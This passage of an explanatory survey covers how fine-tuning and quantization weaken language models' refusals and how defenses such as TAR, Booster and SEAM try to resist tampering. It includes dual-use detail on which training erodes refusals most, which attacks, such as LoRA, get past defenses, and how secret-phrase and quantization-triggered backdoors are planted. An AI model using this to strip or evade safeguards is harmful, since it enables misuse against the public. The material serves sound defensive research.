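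Newer models have the same weakness. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, 84 of the 138 fine-tuned versions complied with a larger share of harmful requests than the original model did, by at least ten percentage points. Training on collections of general instructions weakened refusals the most. All 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models trained on Alpaca, one such collection, crossed the ten-point threshold, with a median rise of 22 points. Training on grade-school math problems or medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Llama 3.1 8B refused to explain how to rob a bank, and still refused after training on 1,600 math problems. When it was trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples instead, it began to list the steps.

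The shop that trains a model on its old customer emails is probably closer to the Alpaca case, because those emails teach the model to respond helpfully to whatever someone asks.

Guo and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with LoRA on the same model, using Alpaca examples and the same 330 harmful requests as the earlier studies:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Score on a general knowledge test |
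|---|---|---|
| None beyond the developer's | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The results for full fine-tuning are dramatic but not very realistic, because an owner would notice that the model was broken. The knowledge test offers four choices per question, so a score of 28.0% is barely better than guessing. The last row should worry owners more, because unsafe answers rose sevenfold while the knowledge score fell by only about three points, which is easy to overlook.

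Eliminating a model's unsafe answers beforehand did little to protect it from later fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained one copy of the model on about 10,000 extra examples of refusals, which reduced its rate of unsafe answers to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 59.6%.

Researchers don't fully know why harmless examples weaken refusals. One theory is that a few unusual examples happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones would. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 examples that should conflict least with safety. This reduced the damage in most comparisons, but more than 52% of answers were still unsafe every time. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in two instruction collections but replaced the human answers with ones the model had written. Training on these did far less harm, which suggests that the damage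 comes from pulling the model toward unfamiliar answers rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning.

Results for narrow tasks conflict. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses after LoRA training on the same collection of math problems that Cao and colleagues found mostly harmless, though both tested Llama 3.1 8B. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) chose the version of each model that performed best at its new task, as an owner would. Llama 3.1 8B's share of harmful replies was 5.1% before training, 6.9% after math training and 3.6% after science training. For a Qwen model with four billion weights, math training lowered the share from 27.0% to 8.5%. Accidental loss is therefore common but far from certain, and an owner can't predict it from the subject of the training data alone.

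### What a careful owner can do

The simplest precaution is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca dataset in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of most-harmful replies fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Using 1,000 examples gave 22.1%, so adding more didn't help much, and both rates stayed far above the 5.5% measured before retraining.

Repairing the model after fine-tuning may work better. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. The models mostly kept their general abilities, though one lost more than ten points on a reading test. A model that refused everything would also score zero, so an owner who repairs a model this way should check that it still answers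 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer.

Owners can also limit the damage by changing how they train. LoRA on a small amount of data did little damage in the table above. Based on Fraser and colleagues' results, having the original model write the training answers should also help, but only when that model can already do the task and needs to learn a format or a habit.

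A more technical option protects the opening words. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues multiplied the training signal for each token by a weight:

*w* = 2σ(β(log *p*₀ − log *p*))

Here *p*₀ is the original model's probability for that token, *p* is the current one, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as training makes the token more likely, at a rate set by β. The researchers set β to 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 for everything after them. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was originally, the weight falls to 0.02 for those early tokens but only to 0.89 for later ones. The model can therefore learn new content while the openings of its replies stay almost fixed.

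On Llama-2-7B-Chat, ordinary training to summarize conversations raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The protected version reached only 3.2%, and its summaries scored nearly as well, at 50.1 against 51.7. On math problems, the protection reduced performance more, lowering accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%. The protection also made training on harmful examples less effective, but an owner who wants that training to work will leave the protection out.

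Other protective methods have been less dependable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a finished LoRA correction to fit the changes made by safety training. On a one-billion-weight Llama model trained on science questions, even the most accurate SafeLoRA version scored eight points lower than ordinary LoRA. On the eight-billion-weight Llama, the most accurate version was less accurate and more harmful than ordinary LoRA for the same task.

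Whatever the method, the owner has to test the refusals again, and one quick test is not enough. Fraser and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning five times, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through the data, one model complied with 73% to 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed. Cao and colleagues saw gaps of up to 26 points between seeds. An owner who retrains a model every month therefore needs to retest it every month, even if the training procedure stays the same.

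Safety results also depend on the test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that after math training, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Evaluators should read a sample of the replies too. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered safety questions with a single letter, and the guard model grading them marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

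Owners with some technical skill can use the probes as a first check that takes little computing. Cao and colleagues read a model's internal numbers just before its reply began, without generating any text, and could rank versions of the model fairly accurately by how much their refusals had weakened. The readings don't carry over from one model to another, so they can't replace a real test.

An owner who finds a problem too late to retrain can try to correct it while the model runs. *HyperSafe* (2026) cut harmful answers to about 0.1% or less on three tests across 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Llama Guard 4, a guard model, left 6.5% and 6.7% on two of the tests and 53.6% on the third. The comparison on the third test is less even, because HyperSafe was trained on other material from the same collection.

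All these checks assume that the owner knows what went into the model. In 2023 Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. It gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase, close to the original model's 1.8%, and to 63.3% with it. Someone who starts from a stranger's modified copy could run every test described here and still miss a backdoor like that.

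## How shrinking a model affects its safety

The model on a phone or laptop is usually a compressed copy of the one its developer tested, and a third party often makes that copy with a single command. Compression can change a model's refusals even if nobody retrains it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable.

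### Why models have to shrink

A model with eight billion weights takes 16 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 4 GB at four bits. Four-bit files are larger in practice because they store some extra numbers and often keep part of the model at 16 bits. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) measured a four-bit Llama 3.1 8B at 5.40 GB.

Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, report that a typical phone or laptop has 8 to 32 GB of memory, which the model has to share with other programs. On an 8 GB phone with other apps open, they found less than 3 GB free. Their program blocked a four-bit model with 2.6 billion weights, which needed about 2.5 GB, from loading. In one of their early experiments, loading a model that was too big, a seven-billion-weight Llama 2, permanently disabled a Samsung phone.

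Owners can save memory by choosing a smaller model or by storing a larger model's weights less precisely, and the second option usually works better. Shekar and colleagues found that a model with 1.7 billion weights stored at three bits (860 MB) predicted text better than one with 360 million weights at 16 bits (724 MB).

### Quantization on five numbers

Suppose a model contains the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.18, 0.04 and −0.46. Four bits can represent 16 different values, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. The program divides the largest weight, 0.70, by 7 to get a scale of 0.10. It then divides every weight by the scale, rounds the result and stores the whole number. When the model runs, the program multiplies by the scale again:

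restored weight = scale × round(weight ÷ scale)

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored | Restored | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.18 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.20 | +0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| −0.46 | −4.6 | −5 | −0.50 | −0.04 |

Rounding causes all the error, which can't exceed half the scale, or 0.05 here. Eight bits allow whole numbers from −127 to 127, which cuts the largest possible error to under 0.003. Two bits allow only −1, 0 and 1, so the five weights become 0.70, 0, 0, 0 and −0.70.

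One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the 0.70 were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30 and the error could reach 0.15. Programs therefore use a separate scale for each small group of weights. Kaya's standard four-bit files use groups of 64, and the extra numbers stored for each group bring the total to 4.5 bits per weight.

Quantization methods differ mainly in how they choose the stored values. Two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to find which errors matter most. Many people instead download files for llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The files have labels such as Q4_K_M, where the digit is roughly the number of bits per value.

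### How a small error changes a refusal

A model gives every possible next token a score. Suppose that after a harmful request, "I" (as in "I cannot") scores 5.20 and "Sure" scores 5.00. If rounding errors in the weights shift these scores to 5.05 and 5.10, a program that always picks the top token will begin the reply with "Sure", and the opening usually determines the rest of the reply. The same errors would not change the top token if the scores had been 9 and 2.

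*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) compressed a model that picks among fixed options and found that the decisions that changed were mostly those where the top option had led only narrowly before. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a similar finding for language models, whose uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones.

Ordinary test scores can miss these changes because gains and losses offset each other. In earlier work cited in the same paper, quantization switched 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while accuracy fell by less than 2%. Safety verdicts on individual prompts can change too. When Kaya compared eight-bit copies of three small models with the originals, an AI judge's verdicts differed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly. A newly harmful reply to one prompt is therefore weak evidence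 that compression made a model less safe.

### Where the studies of quantization disagree

*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the usual view that quantization tends to make models less safe but sometimes makes them refuse more. The size of the effect is disputed.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the most alarming results, from tests of 51 combinations of model and file format. In ten of them, a common measure of text quality held roughly steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ at four bits. The largest drop was in a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model under GPTQ, where refusals fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by eight. Rounding is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the score was probably measuring something other than quality. With llama.cpp files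 of five or more bits, refusals changed by less than three points.

*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) found much smaller effects. Five linguists judged replies to 1,067 risky questions. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies 7.4% of the time at 16 bits, 7.8% at four bits with a method called QUIK, and 13.5% at two bits with another method. In a comparison of more methods, scored by an AI judge, QUIK was the safest four-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral 7B, where it cut the share of safe replies from 84.8% to 76.4%.

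Kaya found that shrinking models changed their safety in opposite directions. A four-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. A four-bit Qwen2.5 3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when Kaya supplied the answer's first eight tokens. A third model showed no significant change.

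To find out why, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights of the two models that had changed, or replaced them with random errors of the same size. On average, the models with these altered errors behaved much like the original models. Doubling the real errors roughly doubled each change, and reversing their signs appeared to push behavior the other way. The effect therefore seems to depend on the exact pattern of errors, which differs from one quantized file to the next. Even at half their real size, the errors made Llama comply 5.8 points less often, although its ability to predict text was almost unchanged.

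This helps explain why two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ cut the model's refusals by 21 to 23 points, but in Kaya's tests AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ made the model comply less. The studies used different prompts as well as different files, so both results may be correct. Both found little change in refusals with Q4_K_M, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after the full set of safety checks.

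Some apparent effects of quantization probably come from training. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave in to harmful requests after quantization with harmless sample data. Before quantization, the model gave in 0.3% of the time.

| Bits per weight | AWQ | AQLM | LLM-QAT | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.5% | 17.1% | 15.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 18.5% | 16.9% | 42.3% |
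| 3 | 29.5% | 28.6% | 25.4% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 40.1% | 36.9% | 82.0% |

All of these methods except AWQ also fine-tune the model, which can weaken refusals by itself. QLoRA did nearly as much damage at eight bits as at four, so rounding can't be the main cause of that damage. When the sample data contained ten harmful examples, QLoRA's four-bit figure reached 85.3%. The AWQ result at eight bits is harder to explain, because Kaya and Kadadekar found almost no effect at that precision.

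The program that runs the model can add further errors. It stores intermediate results from the conversation in a working memory called the KV cache, which some programs also quantize. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 9B refused 72.8% of harmful requests with a full-precision cache, 73.1% with a four-bit cache and 13.4% with a two-bit cache. DeepSeek-7B's refusal rate fell from 51.9% to 32.8% at three bits. Two people running the same model file can therefore get different refusals if their cache settings differ.

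### Pruning and distillation

Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, usually by setting them to zero. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to match the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives each possible next token. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B took von Rad and colleagues 10 to 17 minutes, but they estimate that distilling it took its developer at least 120 hours on a large cluster. Owners therefore mostly quantize and leave distillation to developers.

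Von Rad and colleagues compared all three on two models, scoring each compressed version as a percentage of the original:

| Compression | Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B | Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98% | 87% | 93% | 95% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84% | 81% | 87% | 99% |
| Pruning half the weights (Wanda) | 101% | 40% | 77% | 79% |
| Distillation to about half the size | 84% | 61% | 72% | 57% |

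The safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless requests. Across 17 compressed models, it had essentially no correlation with how much ability each model kept (−0.04). The pruned Llama kept its full safety score but lost most of its reasoning ability, while Qwen quantized with GPTQ kept 99% of its reasoning ability but only 87% of its safety score. Pruning didn't make the file smaller, because the program still stored the zeroed weights.

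There is little evidence on how distillation affects safety. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that distilling a three-billion-weight Qwen model from a seven-billion-weight one improved the smaller model's scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. But the study didn't test refusals, and it used Alpaca, the instruction dataset that weakened refusals in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. In von Rad and colleagues' comparison, the distilled models were less safe than their teachers.

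### Repairing a quantized model

Chen and colleagues' repair method, Q-resafe, uses the original model to retrain the quantized one. It sends the same prompts to both models and pairs their replies, treating the original's as the better one. To identify the weights that matter most for safety, it multiplies each weight by how strongly the training error responds to changes in it. By default it selects the top 60% and repeats the selection during training.

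The training adjusts only those weights, through a LoRA correction that the program rounds to the same low precision as the rest of the model. For each pair of replies, it minimizes

*L* = −log σ(β[log(*p*₊/*q*₊) − log(*p*₋/*q*₋)])

Here *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities that the model under repair gives to the original's reply and the quantized model's reply, and *q*₊ and *q*₋ are those probabilities before the repair. The function σ is the same as before, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls as the original's reply becomes more likely and the quantized model's reply less likely. Nobody has to label the replies, but the method also copies any harmful replies the original gives.

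On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the repaired four-bit model complied with 1.8% of harmful requests, compared to 16.9% to 42.3% for the methods in the table above. The repair was only partial at two bits, where the model still complied with 12.4%. Training only selected weights mainly saves time. The same kind of training on all the weights worked about as well, with both approaches at 2.4% on a model quantized with QLoRA, but it took 3.8 hours of processor time instead of 1.2.

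A version for AWQ skips the training and keeps the important weights at 16 bits. Chen and colleagues tested it with altered sampling settings, which make the model choose less likely words. At the setting where AWQ did worst, the original model gave in to harmful requests 25.1% of the time, the AWQ model 42.4% and the repaired model 25.0%. But if this version also protected 60% of the weights, it would average 11.2 bits per weight, and a model with eight billion weights would need about 11 GB.

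These results come from the method's inventors and cover two models that are now old. Later proposals such as *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) and *Q-realign* (2026) aim to preserve safety during quantization itself.

### Size, training or compression?

Small models often do badly on safety tests, but compression is only part of the reason. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on unsafe requests. Before compression, the four-billion-weight model complied with 14.7% of the requests and the 1.7-billion-weight model with 56.7%. Simple four-bit quantization raised these figures to 19.0% and 77.6%. The gap between the two models was much larger than the effect of compression on either. The 77.6% figure is hard to interpret because 42% of the smaller model's replies had become repetitive nonsense.

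Training can matter more than size. Kharinaev and colleagues used an AI judge to rate replies from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which are nearly the same size. It rated 93.1% of Llama's replies safe and 84.8% of Mistral's. The researchers describe only Llama as safety-trained. A version of Llama modified to remove its refusals scored 63.3% at the same size and precision.

A model's size seems to affect how well its safety survives compression. Under AWQ and GPTQ, Kadadekar's one-billion-weight Llama lost about three times as many points of refusal as the three-billion-weight one. In Lin and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 63% to 64% overall at four bits, compared with 45% to 52% for four uncompressed models with 500 million weights or fewer. But larger models did not always score higher. The uncompressed Qwen models with three and seven billion weights scored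 only 55%, mainly because of low fairness scores. For someone with a fixed amount of memory, a well-trained larger model at four bits is probably a better choice than a tiny one at full precision, if it passes a refusal test.

### Testing the file that ships

Safety tests have to use the exact file that people will run, with the same software and settings. A developer's published results for the 16-bit model don't cover a 4-bit copy that someone else made from it. Developers can partly solve this problem by releasing a quantized file themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and testing that file.

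The most informative test is to send the same prompts to the original model and the compressed copy. Of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, only the original Llama complied with 54, and only the four-bit copy complied with 13. If compression had only added noise, these 67 disagreements would have split about evenly. As with a retrained model, the test should also include harmless requests.

Kadadekar proposes a first check that needs fewer resources and measures whether a model's refusals have lost their usual opening phrases. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and cleared 23 of the 45 compressed files, but Kadadekar tuned it on those same files, so it would need adjusting before use on others. Kaya recommends compressing to eight bits where memory allows. Zhou and colleagues cite the safety effects of compression as one reason to put separate checks around a small model.

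An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it. A downloader can check that the file comes from a known publisher and that its digital fingerprint matches the published one. Shekar and colleagues' program does this automatically and deletes any file that fails. A match shows only that the publisher released that file, so the downloader still has to test how the model behaves.

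## Training refusals to survive tampering

Mixing refusals into the training data and repairing a quantized copy both work only if the model's owner wants the refusals to last. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers can impose these measures on its customers, but nobody can impose them on someone who has downloaded the weights. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) therefore focuses on defenses that the developer applies before release and that stay in every copy of the weights.

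The developer of a self-hosted model has only one chance to build in defenses because, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, nobody can "unrelease" a model. They add that developers also have a legal reason to do so, since a developer whose model is easy to use for serious harm may have failed in its duty of reasonable care.

Researchers have to measure both how safe a model is after an attack and how capable it is before one, because a defense can resist tampering by making the model useless. For example, if a developer replaced the weights with random noise, a little fine-tuning would not make the model dangerous, but it would have no capabilities left to protect. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that the attacker has limited computing power, because someone with a large share of the original training budget could train a new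 model without safeguards.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack

Ordinary safety training looks for weights that make the model safe as it stands. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, looks for weights that will still be safe after someone else has fine-tuned them. It starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests and repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 64 updates, as an attacker would.
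2. At several points during this simulated attack, measure how strongly the copy prefers harmful answers to refusals, using examples that the attack did not train on.
3. Calculate which change to the copy's weights would make it prefer refusals again, and apply that change to the original weights.
4. In the same update, adjust the original weights to preserve the model's ordinary abilities.

The program then throws the copy away and simulates another attack on the updated weights. In mathematical terms, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

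λ₁ · E[*L*(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · *R*(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. The loss *L* rises as the attacked model comes to prefer harmful answers. It has the same form as the loss Chen and colleagues used to repair quantized models, with the refusal as the better reply. *R*, which covers ordinary ability, is the model's error in predicting ordinary text plus the squared distance between its hidden states on that text and those of the starting model. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two goals.

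In step 3, TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift, so that attack(θ) = θ + *d*. Moving θ then moves the attacked weights by the same amount, and a correction calculated for the copy also applies to the original. This is an approximation, because a real attack would make different updates if it started from different weights. Calculating the exact effect of a change in the original weights on the attacked model would require tracing it through all 64 updates, which takes too much computation.

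Tamirisa and colleagues applied 100 rounds of this training, or 6,400 simulated updates, to Llama 3 8B. They then attacked the resulting model in five ways, each time training it for ten passes through 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. The table shows how often a standard set of jailbreak prompts worked before and after those attacks. It also includes circuit breakers, a method described below.

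| Version of Llama 3 8B | Conversation score, out of 10 | Jailbreaks that worked before retraining | Jailbreaks that worked after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| With circuit breakers | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| With TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR lowered the rate after retraining by about nine percentage points, but it made the model noticeably worse at conversation. Even before any tampering, jailbreaks worked on the protected model about twice as often as on the model Meta released, so TAR as tested would have left most honest users with a worse and less safe model. Tamirisa and colleagues write that safety before tampering was not their priority and suggest combining TAR with something like circuit breakers.

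TAR worked much better at keeping a model from regaining dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama 3 8B, then tried to restore it with 26 different fine-tuning attacks, typically of 500 updates. After the attacks, the model averaged 35.2% on multiple-choice biosecurity questions, compared with 70.5% for an unprotected model and 25% for guessing. TAR also lowered the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. The average loss on other subjects was 10.6 points across the biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity experiments.

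The defense clearly failed against some attacks, despite the 35.2% average. Two of the 26 attacks used LoRA, the low-memory method that most owners would choose, and they brought the biosecurity score back to 68% and 62%. The attacks simulated during training had all adjusted every weight instead of using LoRA.

TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer simulates during training. An early version did badly against attacks that combined a period of harmless training with a period of harmful training, so the researchers added such attacks to the simulations. The average score after these attacks (lower is better) fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. The researchers take this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one by one. But developers have to finish patching before release, and attackers can choose a method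 after that.

Honest owners can still fine-tune a TAR model. After training on economics texts, the biosecurity version improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its score on dangerous questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The researchers warn that an owner whose data happens to include some restricted material could end up with a model that does badly at everything.

The method needs a lot of computing power. The researchers used eight data-center chips, each with 80 GB of memory, for a model with eight billion weights, and they describe larger models as a challenge.

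### From thousands of updates to hundreds

TAR's best-known claim became weaker between versions of the paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. In an early version, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning updates, and reported tests of up to 5,000. In the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they claimed this for hundreds of updates.

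In between, another research team found that the protection at 1,000 updates depended on the order in which the attacker's program read its training data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a fault in their data-loading software, which ignored the random seeds they had chosen and used a default one. As a result, their test attacks read the data only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used. With the fault corrected, the safeguard consistently held for 500 updates against nearly all the attacks, but results at 1,000 varied.

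They also found that the ordinary text they used to preserve the model's abilities contained a lot of the material they were trying to remove, which had left a weakness that people could exploit through prompts alone. The team cleaned the data and trained new models, and the figures above are from those models.

Neither mistake was unusual, and 28 different test attacks had revealed neither. Any developer who tests its defense with the same software it used for training could make the first one.

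### Booster: looking one step ahead

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate only a single harmful update. Where TAR tries to make the attacked model safe, Booster tries to make each harmful update teach the model less. It minimizes

*f*(*w*) + λ[*h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − α*ĝ*)]

The weights are *w*, *f* is the model's loss on refusals, and *h* is its loss on harmful answers, which falls as the model learns to produce them. The gradient of *h* lists how fast *h* rises as each weight increases. Training lowers a loss by moving the weights against its gradient. In the formula, *ĝ* is the gradient of *h* scaled to length one, and α is the size of the step. The part in square brackets is how much the model would learn from one step of training on harmful answers.

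Suppose the harmful loss is 3.0 and one step would cut it to 2.4. The bracket is then 0.6, which adds 3.0 to the total when λ is 5, the researchers' default. If the loss instead started at 1.5 and fell only to 1.4, the bracket would add just 0.5. Booster would favor the second model even though it is already more likely to give harmful answers. Huang and colleagues saw this pattern in practice, where their protected model began with a lower harmful loss than the ordinary one, but the loss then fell much more slowly.

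They designed Booster for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, where a few harmful examples may be hidden among many harmless ones. In their main test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples, mostly of a task that involves judging whether film reviews are positive, and varied the share of harmful examples:

| Harmful examples in the data | Unsafe answers, ordinary safety training | Unsafe answers, Booster |
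|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 21.9% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 49.3% | 14.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% |

Booster did not reduce accuracy on the film-review task. When 10% of the data was harmful, it also cut unsafe answers on two newer models, from 64.3% to 11.2% for Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% for Qwen2 7B.

The protection weakened quickly as the amount of data grew. With 2,500 examples, 10% of them still harmful, Llama's rate of unsafe answers reached 50.9%, compared with 75.3% without Booster. The owner of a self-hosted model can use as much harmful data as they like and leave out the film reviews, so these tests are weak evidence about how Booster would hold up against a determined attacker. When the harmless data consisted of general instructions, Booster lowered unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%. This is a problem for honest owners, because general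 instructions also did the most accidental damage to refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

Each training step requires three gradient calculations instead of one. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and used 8.5 GB more memory, but the developer only has to do it once. The defense is also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the step size α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised unsafe answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, more than twice the rate with no defense.

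### SEAM: models that break when retrained

An attacker who removes a model's refusals normally keeps its other abilities. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this with SEAM, a method that trains a model so that learning to give harmful answers damages its general ability. They credit the idea of self-destructing models to a 2023 paper by Henderson and colleagues, and argue that earlier attempts failed against strong attacks because they did not link harmful learning closely enough to general learning.

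SEAM ties them together through their gradients. Let *g*ₐ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient of the loss on ordinary ones. The method minimizes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ) = (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ) / (|*g*ₐ| |*g*ᵦ|)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. When the cosine is near −1, a step that lowers the harmful loss raises the ordinary loss.

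A model with only two weights shows how this works. Suppose the harmful gradient is (3, 4). An attacker who takes a step of 0.01 against it changes the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). To estimate the effect on any loss, multiply that loss's gradient by the change, weight by weight, and add the results. The harmful loss changes by 3 × (−0.03) + 4 × (−0.04) = −0.25, which is what the attacker wants. The effect on ordinary ability depends on the other gradient:

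| | Ordinary gradient | Cosine | Change in harmful loss | Change in ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at right angles | (4, −3) | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Gradients nearly opposed | (−4, −3) | −0.96 | −0.25 | +0.24 |

The attacker's step doesn't reduce the model's ordinary performance in the top row, but in the bottom row it worsens ordinary performance almost as fast as it improves harmful performance.

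The full objective has two more parts:

*L* = *L*(unlearn) + α*L*(refuse) + β cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ)

The unlearning part pushes the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more along the way. The refusal part trains the model to refuse harmful requests and also keeps it stable. Without the refusal part, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of guessing. Without the cosine part, attacks no longer damaged the model.

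They tested SEAM on five models with three to eight billion weights. In the main experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 harmful examples at different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They repeated each attack 20 times. A classifier rated how harmful the answers were, and four standard tests measured general ability:

| Learning rate | Harm rating, ordinary model | General ability, ordinary model | Harm rating, SEAM | General ability, SEAM |
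|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The harm ratings in the last two rows are near zero because by then the model could no longer produce useful text on any subject, not because it refused.

SEAM did little harm to the model's performance before an attack. Its general ability score fell from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the protected model wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 24% for the original. Fine-tuning it for ordinary tasks worked about as well as before. The cosine part roughly tripled the training time, even though the researchers avoided the most compute-intensive calculation by using small shifts in the weights to estimate how the gradients change.

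Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the harm rating exceeds 10% while general ability stays above 30%. They report that no attack in their main comparison succeeded. One did succeed in a separate experiment, where they built the defense, SEAM, from seven categories of harm and attacked with seven others. The gentlest attack produced a harm rating of 11.7% with general ability at 49.7%. SEAM still helped, since the unprotected model reached 27.1% under the same attack, but developers should worry most about attacks that use kinds of harm the defense wasn't built from, because nobody can list every kind in advance.

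The defense also relies on the attacker following the harmful gradient. When the researchers mixed up to 20% harmful examples into ordinary data, the protected model kept both its safety and its ability. They report that SEAM also withstood two attacks designed with it in mind. But they have not tested it on very large models, and they leave open how it would perform against an attacker who optimizes for one harmful task while trying to preserve the model's other abilities.

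An attacker whose copy of the model self-destructs can also start again from the original download with other settings, so each failure wastes only the time and electricity of one training run.

Other teams have since built variations. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed output, SDD makes good answers less likely during harmful fine-tuning, and Token Buncher defends against attackers who use reinforcement learning to reward a model for the answers they want.

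TAR and SEAM are designed to resist only fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got around both defenses without retraining the models.

### Circuit breakers: disrupting harmful answers from inside

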